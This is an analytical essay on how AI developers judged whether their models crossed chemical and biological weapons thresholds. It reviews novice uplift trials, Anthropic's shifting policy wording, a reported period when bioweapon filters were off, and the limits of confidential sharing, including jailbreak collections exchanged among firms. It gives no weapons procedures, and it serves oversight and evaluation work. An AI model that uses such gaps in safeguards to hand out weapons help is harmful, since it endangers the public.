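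Which measure is stricter depends on the control group's score. If the control group scores *c*%, a model reaches a ratio of 2.8 by adding 1.8 × *c* points, which equals 25 points when *c* is about 14. The ratio is stricter than the points rule only when the control group scores below that. Once the control group scores more than about 36%, no model can exceed a ratio of 2.8. So if a company uses a ratio and lets its control group use better public tools over time, the limit becomes harder to reach.

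Measuring uplift in points seems better than using a ratio because the number of extra attacks depends on the difference in the chance of success, but the marks in this trial are not chances of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so it may be that none would have worked, with or without Claude, and that the real difference was zero. People who prefer ratios can argue that a relative improvement is more likely than a difference in marks to carry over from a rubric to the world, but nobody has shown this. Anthropic admitted that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into real uplift, and that it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

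The trial was better at ranking models. Under the same rubric, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53, Sonnet 4 had 1.70 and Opus 4 had 2.53, which matches the order most people would have expected. But Anthropic didn't stick to the cut-off of 2.8. That is a problem for supporters of numerical cut-offs, who could reasonably argue that a good ranking is enough if developers pick a point on the scale, accept that it's partly arbitrary and stick to it, as with speed limits.

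### OpenAI's "High" classification

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was acting as a precaution. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold that Google sets just below its CBRN level.

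Outsiders had less evidence to assess in OpenAI's case. They could read its test scores and its red-teamers' conclusions, but there was no recent comparison between people with and without the model, so they had no ratio or percentage showing how much it helped.

Three companies reached the edge of their thresholds in one summer, but this is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be, because the companies share some of their tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, circulates among the major developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The three decisions do show that the tests normally used to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold could no longer do so.

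### Novices in a real laboratory

The next step was to test what beginners could do in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding a large study of this kind with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. An advisory board of biosafety and national security experts would review any results before publication.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks, which used harmless materials and were meant to represent the skills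 needed to produce a virus. The staff who assessed the work didn't know who had used AI.

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, which was completing the three central tasks. Four of its 77 members succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

Other results lean gently the other way. On cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the control group did, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session the gap was significant, though the researchers didn't correct for having looked at several tasks. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the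 chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model.)

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research team's own plain-language account, concludes that there was probably no large effect. This is fair, but it depends heavily on the word "large", because the trial might easily have missed an effect that a safety team would care about. Before the trial, the team expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks, and outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

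The pooled estimate is more informative, and its upper end of 2.62 is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable. This shouldn't count as a pass, because the estimate is for a single task, Anthropic's limit was for a whole project, and gains can multiply across tasks. If a model multiplied the odds of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, the combined improvement would be nearly 2.9. But for the trial's own three-task sequence, the same statistical model gave only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The tasks were also simpler than real ones in some respects, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

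Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. By the end, the people with AI thought it had helped them less than they had thought in the second week, while the people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier AI users did no better at cell culture than lighter users. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, skills that experts take for granted when they write benchmarks.

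The Forum's members have a stake in the result, and the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered the main measure in advance and published their analysis code, so a sceptic can check most of the important points.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which compared employees who had a reasoning model with employees who had only the internet. None of them had laboratory experience. The pilot shows that the method is workable, but pilots of this size give little information about how big the effect is.

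### Novices at a computer

A second study from the same month found a much bigger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

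The study was smaller and less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it, and 47 with a technical background did a coding task either with AI or without it. A few participants found some of the test questions online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, which may make the novices who beat them look more capable than they are. The 4.16 figure is a ratio, so it doesn't by itself show whether accuracy rose from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%.

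Even so, the lower end of the interval is well above what chance would explain. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 report found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those using only the internet to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure.

The two February studies used models of about the same age, so better models don't explain the gap between their results. The most likely explanation is that AI in 2025 was far better at helping people answer questions than at helping them do hands-on work. The models would have crossed a numerical cut-off based on the computer tasks but not one based on the laboratory tasks. An expert panel using its judgement instead would have faced the same conflict, with no more data to resolve it.

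Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the novices were often not getting the models' full performance. This is a reason to doubt that the modest laboratory result will last, because users are still learning to use the models and newer systems need less from them.

Researchers also disagree about how much the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier and create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His example shows that a determined person can overcome practical obstacles that defeat most volunteers. But he did this long before chatbots existed, so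 his case is better evidence of what people can do without AI than of how much AI helps them, and success with explosives may not carry over to viruses.

### Anthropic's explanation of the ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time the results came in.

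The best laboratory evidence comes from Hong and colleagues' trial, which used models that hardly anyone would now choose. Participants started in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 came out before they finished, and publication took another six months. By December 2026 all of these models were several generations old. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

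Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It concluded that its uncertainty about whether a model had crossed weakened the public case for action. A precautionary rule lets a company decide what to do when it can't rule out that a model is dangerous, but that uncertainty is unlikely to persuade a legislature to act.

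### The findings of 2026

Anthropic's newer system cards call the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and the threshold for novel ones CB-2. Over the year, the company went from being unsure whether its models had crossed CB-1 to being unsure whether they had crossed CB-2.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported on expert red-teaming and two uplift trials of Claude Mythos Preview. PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a significant gain of 27 points and a ratio of 1.7, although none of the plans was fully workable. The experts gained considerably more points than novices had with Sonnet 4 a year earlier, but their ratio was no higher.

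Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed in June, are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it didn't cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

That last belief would have been hard to reconcile with a finding of "not crossed" under the 2025 wording, because CBRN-4 covered substantial help to state programmes. CB-2, which Anthropic had reworded a few weeks earlier, counts only the replacement of scarce experts. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version considers only this route to a novel weapon. The verdict in this case seems to have depended on the definition as much as on any test result, though there is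 no evidence that Anthropic changed the wording to suit the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, also treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. By September, Anthropic was firmer about the lower threshold. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities, whereas with Opus 4 it could say only that it wasn't sure. It described these capabilities as being able to meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This is looser than the policy's own description, which requires *significant* help and covers deploying the weapon as well as making it. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

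MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the public evidence for that second judgement. It found in its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* that the judgement rested mostly on tests that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May, several models earlier. They want third parties to run evaluations as well. Labour-intensive tests are probably better for this threshold, but they are hard to repeat for every release when releases come every couple of months.

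Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. According to a news summary carried by Webull, the company acted as though its models had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. It rated the risk from both kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons. The rating takes account of safeguards, so Anthropic can rate the risk as low even when a model is over a threshold.

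That reasoning depends on the safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some of them were not running from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with ASL-3 protections, until April 2026. Anthropic said that it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, and acknowledged that there might be similar gaps elsewhere. Better tests would not have prevented this failure, because Anthropic had already made a cautious decision about the threshold, on difficult evidence, and then didn't fully carry it out.

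By November the lower threshold barely distinguished among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two versions, one for the general public with strong biology safeguards and one for vetted organisations. The practical question is now who may use such a model with fewer protections, since its need for protections is no longer in doubt.

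### Evidence that would settle it

A bigger laboratory trial would help most with the lower threshold. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Researchers could use fewer people if they chose tasks that more people finish, or measured progress through the steps as well as final success.

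Researchers would also have to update the trial as new models are released. They could run it continuously, with a standing internet-only control group and a new AI group for each major release. The control group's results don't depend on which model is newest, so researchers could reuse them for a while. They could also measure how the effect changes from one model to the next, which a single trial can't show. A continuous trial would be expensive, and it makes more sense for several developers to share one than for each to run its own.

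The evidence for the higher threshold, CB-2, has a gap because the published laboratory trials have studied novices and the trials with experts have stopped at written plans. CB-2 is about replacing people with rare skills, so the relevant comparison is between a good team that has the model and a good team that has the specialist. Researchers could make this comparison on a hard but harmless problem. A few teams would be enough to show that the model was nowhere near as good as the specialist, but showing that it was as good would take many more.

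Even excellent trials can't justify a particular cut-off until researchers know how test scores relate to practical results. To find out, they could have the same people write a plan for a harmless project and then attempt it in the laboratory. If a gain of 25 points on the plan reliably went with a particular gain in the laboratory, there would be a basis for a cut-off based on plans, and companies could use the cheaper test with some confidence. If the two were barely related, much of the existing evidence, including the trial that helped decide the case of Claude Opus 4, would be much weaker than it appears.

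## What has confidential sharing achieved so far?

Even with tests, developers have to use a good deal of judgement. Restricted sharing, the usual compromise between secrecy and publication, would let a few informed outsiders examine that judgement. But it meets the demand for scrutiny only if the company shares the material and is willing to change its mind in response. There is much more public information about what companies planned to share than about what happened afterwards.

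### The promise to share the list

Anthropic's promise to share its list of CBRN capabilities lasted about sixteen months. It last appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits the promise and does not mention the list.

In the changelog, Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post that explains the larger changes at some length but doesn't mention the list. Anthropic's page of past versions has marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which changed the most. Readers have to compare it with the previous version themselves to see what was removed. The later changelog entries, up to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), deal with other matters.

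Careful readers could easily miss the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund examine the rewrite in detail, including the weaker commitment to pause development and the removal of radiological and nuclear risks, but they don't discuss the list.

None of this shows that Anthropic stopped keeping a list, or that it never sent one to anybody. A company can give a document to a government without promising to do so in a public policy. Anthropic may also have moved the list to its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, announced in December 2025 to meet California's Senate Bill 53, though the announcement doesn't mention a list. The framework covers all four CBRN domains and sets out tiers for evaluating what models can do, so radiological and nuclear threats were still part of Anthropic's compliance work when it removed them from its voluntary policy two months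 later.

In the same announcement, Anthropic praised the California law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The promise to share the list was then quietly removed from the voluntary policy, whatever happened to the list itself. The law didn't prevent this because it doesn't clearly cover such lists.

Williams and Freund argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. That could justify dropping this promise, for instance if the institutes hadn't wanted the list or Anthropic's lawyers had advised against sending it. But the argument depends on the company explaining itself. Anthropic could have done that with one sentence in the changelog, without revealing any entries on the list.

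### A different promise, to policymakers

Version 3.0 added another promise to share information, which remains in version 3.4. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will "identify the most concerning specific threat pathways", write policy recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats early, and share all this with policymakers.

The package of threat pathways and recommendations may well do more for public safety than the old promise, but it is a poor check on the company. The list named abilities that would lead Anthropic to strengthen its protections, so an expert who read it could tell Anthropic that it was worrying about the wrong things. A threat pathway is a route by which somebody might cause harm, and the recommendations cover how governments should respond. An official could use the whole package to improve disease surveillance and still not know whether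 Anthropic had set its own cut-off sensibly.

The new promise also covers less. The old footnote applied to CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training. Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having crossed the threshold that replaced CBRN-3, but it makes no comparable promise for that threshold.

It is also unclear whether the new promise has taken effect. Anthropic lists its planned measures beside the threshold that would call for them, so the natural reading is that it must share this material with policymakers only once a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold. In September 2026 it judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed that threshold.

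The definition of that threshold has also changed. Until late May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In June, Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the old wording, that might have triggered the promise to share, depending on how destructive a weapon Anthropic had in mind. It didn't trigger the promise under the current wording, which requires a model to replace scarce experts. Anthropic could still share the material before the threshold is met.

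The promise is also not especially firm. Anthropic says its column of planned measures summarizes commitments made elsewhere in the policy or in associated documents. The rest of the policy doesn't mention threat pathways, so this commitment is presumably in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of goals that Anthropic says are not "hard commitments".

Version 3.0 also omits two earlier commitments involving the US government. One was a promise to notify officials when a model needs more than standard protections. Its loss matters little, since Anthropic announces such protections publicly. The other was an expectation that officials would get evaluation details for an unreleased model, and its loss is more serious. Version 3.0 partly made up for this at first by committing Anthropic to publish a discussion of any internal model that posed significantly greater risks than its public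 ones under any of its thresholds. By version 3.4, Anthropic had limited that commitment to risks from automated research and from misaligned models (roughly, ones that might pursue goals their developers didn't intend), so it wouldn't necessarily have to discuss an unreleased model with a worrying biological ability. Anthropic may have reasoned that biological misuse mostly requires outside users. California law also still requires it to send officials summaries of risks from internal use.

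### What the Forum's members exchanged

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum at least reported that its member firms had "successfully shared" the information their agreement covers, namely vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

The Forum's examples of what members actually exchanged are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions) and improved safety protocols. These mostly concern how well a model's protections work. The Forum mentions CBRN when describing the scheme's purpose and as an example of what members *may* share about capabilities. Since capabilities of concern also include hacking and autonomous action, the Forum's statement could be true even if no member had shared information about a weapons-related capability.

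The Forum doesn't say how many exchanges there were, when they took place or which firms contributed. They could have been anything from detailed monthly warnings about biology among six companies to a single memo from one of them.

The best sign that members discussed biology is that the Forum used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for *dual-use prompts* in biology and hacking. These are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Members could hardly have done this without discussing which biological requests worry them, which is close to what a capability list contains. The Forum planned to say more about these resources later in 2026.

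It also says the shared information supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but it names no test, safeguard or threshold that any of them changed. Anthropic used one shared tool, the Virology Capabilities Test, in its decision on Claude Opus 4, but already considered the test saturated, so the test probably had little effect on the outcome.

Governments were still largely outside this arrangement. The Forum's founding mandate included sharing with them, but in February 2026 the Forum said it would build secure channels to governments "as needed". Even if Anthropic did give the Forum its list, the institutes would probably have needed their own copy.

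### Have the institutes changed a decision?

The British and American institutes contributed to the decision on Claude Opus 4, since Anthropic relied on their analysis for chemical weapons. It is harder to argue that their analysis changed the result, because the biological evidence was enough on its own to make Anthropic strengthen its protections. A sceptic would want a case in which a company changed course after hearing from an institute, and Opus 4 doesn't look like one. A system card that names an institute among the testers shows that it took part, but to judge whether it changed the decision, readers also need to know what the company thought beforehand.

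An institute's confidential findings are now less likely to change a decision about the lower threshold, because Anthropic already treats its most capable models as having crossed it. They could make more difference to decisions about the novel-weapons threshold, where Anthropic has admitted it is unsure, and to judgments about whether the safeguards work.

Secrecy can also hide real influence. The US nuclear weapons agency gave Anthropic only high-level results from its tests of Opus 4. If an agency with classified knowledge warns a company about a model, the company may act on the warning without learning the reason, and so be unable to publish it. The best-documented result of confidential sharing so far is the nuclear classifier, which came from a list that the agency gave Anthropic. The classifier is evidence that officials can help build a safeguard, but not that they have ever corrected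 a company's own list or cut-off.

### An outsider who disagreed

The most instructive example of confidential access concerns automated research rather than weapons. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for a review of the automated research section of the company's February 2026 Risk Report. That section argued that the catastrophic risk was very low, but METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was able to publish this criticism, which is substantial even though it is not a finding that the risk was high.

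METR published both its original review and a later revision, with an appendix explaining its process and the differences between the two versions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists private material including a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. This lets readers tell which criticisms they can check against the public report and which they have to take on trust.

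METR also noticed that the report relied substantially on evidence readers couldn't see, including internal test suites, although Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions. A report that appears complete could rely on a confidential capability list in the same way, and rules about redaction wouldn't cover it.

Anthropic's newest route to a similar review is a request from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but as far as the public record shows, nobody has yet used it for biology. According to the blogger thezvi, the Trust did not request a review of the August Risk Report and should at least do so next time. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its filters in the report's chemical and biological section, which The Next Web considered the most serious part. Roughly 50,000 people had access during the lapse, and the Trust could have asked an outside reviewer how hard the company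 had looked for misuse.

### Fewer readers inside Anthropic

Anthropic has twice changed how much of its assessments its own staff can see. Under version 2.2, most saw only summaries. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised the unredacted Risk Report to everyone with regular clearance. In version 3.4, in July 2026, it cut that to at least 200 employees, with a minimally redacted version for the rest.

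Anthropic's stated reasons are that some material is sensitive and that the company has grown. It doesn't say what the sensitive material is about, which could be weapons, security or something else.

The July rule still gives ordinary staff more than they got in 2025. But Anthropic relies on readers of the full report to object if the public version leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge it, which is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review. With fewer readers, such omissions are less likely to be noticed. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the 200 readers or whether any of them must know biology, and twenty biologists would probably check a chapter about weapons better than 200 software engineers. Staff can complain anonymously, but it is easier to guess who wrote a complaint when only 200 people could have written it.

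By July, Anthropic had also dropped version 3.0's requirement that "separate internal reviewers" comment on each report. It now commits to seeking comprehensive internal feedback, which could come from people closer to the work.

The July change may also indicate who would receive a capability list. If Anthropic thinks some material is too sensitive for most of its own cleared staff, it would be odd to send it to five competitors. A government institute that can handle classified documents is a more natural recipient.

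### Showing that sharing works

A company can report that it has finished confidential work without revealing the contents. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. A company that publishes details like these could also say whether it had sent a capability list to an institute.

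Proof that an institute received the list isn't enough, since the institute might not have read it. It would be more useful for a developer to say, for example, that it gave its current list to two government bodies in March, that they proposed nine changes, and that it accepted five, one of which led to a new test (these details are invented). An attacker would learn almost nothing from that. The same approach would work for the other arrangements.

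| What is shared | Evidence that sharing happened | Evidence that it made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's capability list | The kinds of recipient, the date and the version number | How many changes the recipients proposed, and how many the developer accepted |
| Threat pathways for policymakers | Which part of government received them, and when | Whether officials acted on any of the recommendations |
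| Information between Forum members | Yearly totals for each category, with CBRN counted separately, and the number of firms that contributed | How many items led another member to change a test or a safeguard |
| A model, for an institute to test | How long the institute had, and what access | The developer's provisional verdict before the institute reported, and its final one |
| Unredacted reports, inside a company | How many employees read them, and who chose the readers | How many objected, and what the company did about it |

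Some of these figures could reveal which member they refer to. If the Forum announced a single CBRN warning in a month when one member was about to launch a model, readers would guess whose model it was. Yearly totals reduce this risk, but with only six members the Forum might also need to use ranges such as "fewer than five".

The figures can also mislead. A recipient may propose no changes because the list was very good or because nobody looked at it properly. A company could also pad its totals by sharing trivial items. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic's new transparency measures still depend largely on self-reporting, because the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Counts supplied by the company would have the same weakness.

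An institute's account of the sharing would be worth more than the developer's. Without describing its objections, the institute could publish two sentences confirming that it had received the developer's list, had enough time and expertise to assess it, and was satisfied with the answers to its main objections. If it confirmed only that it had received the list, readers might infer that it couldn't vouch for the rest.
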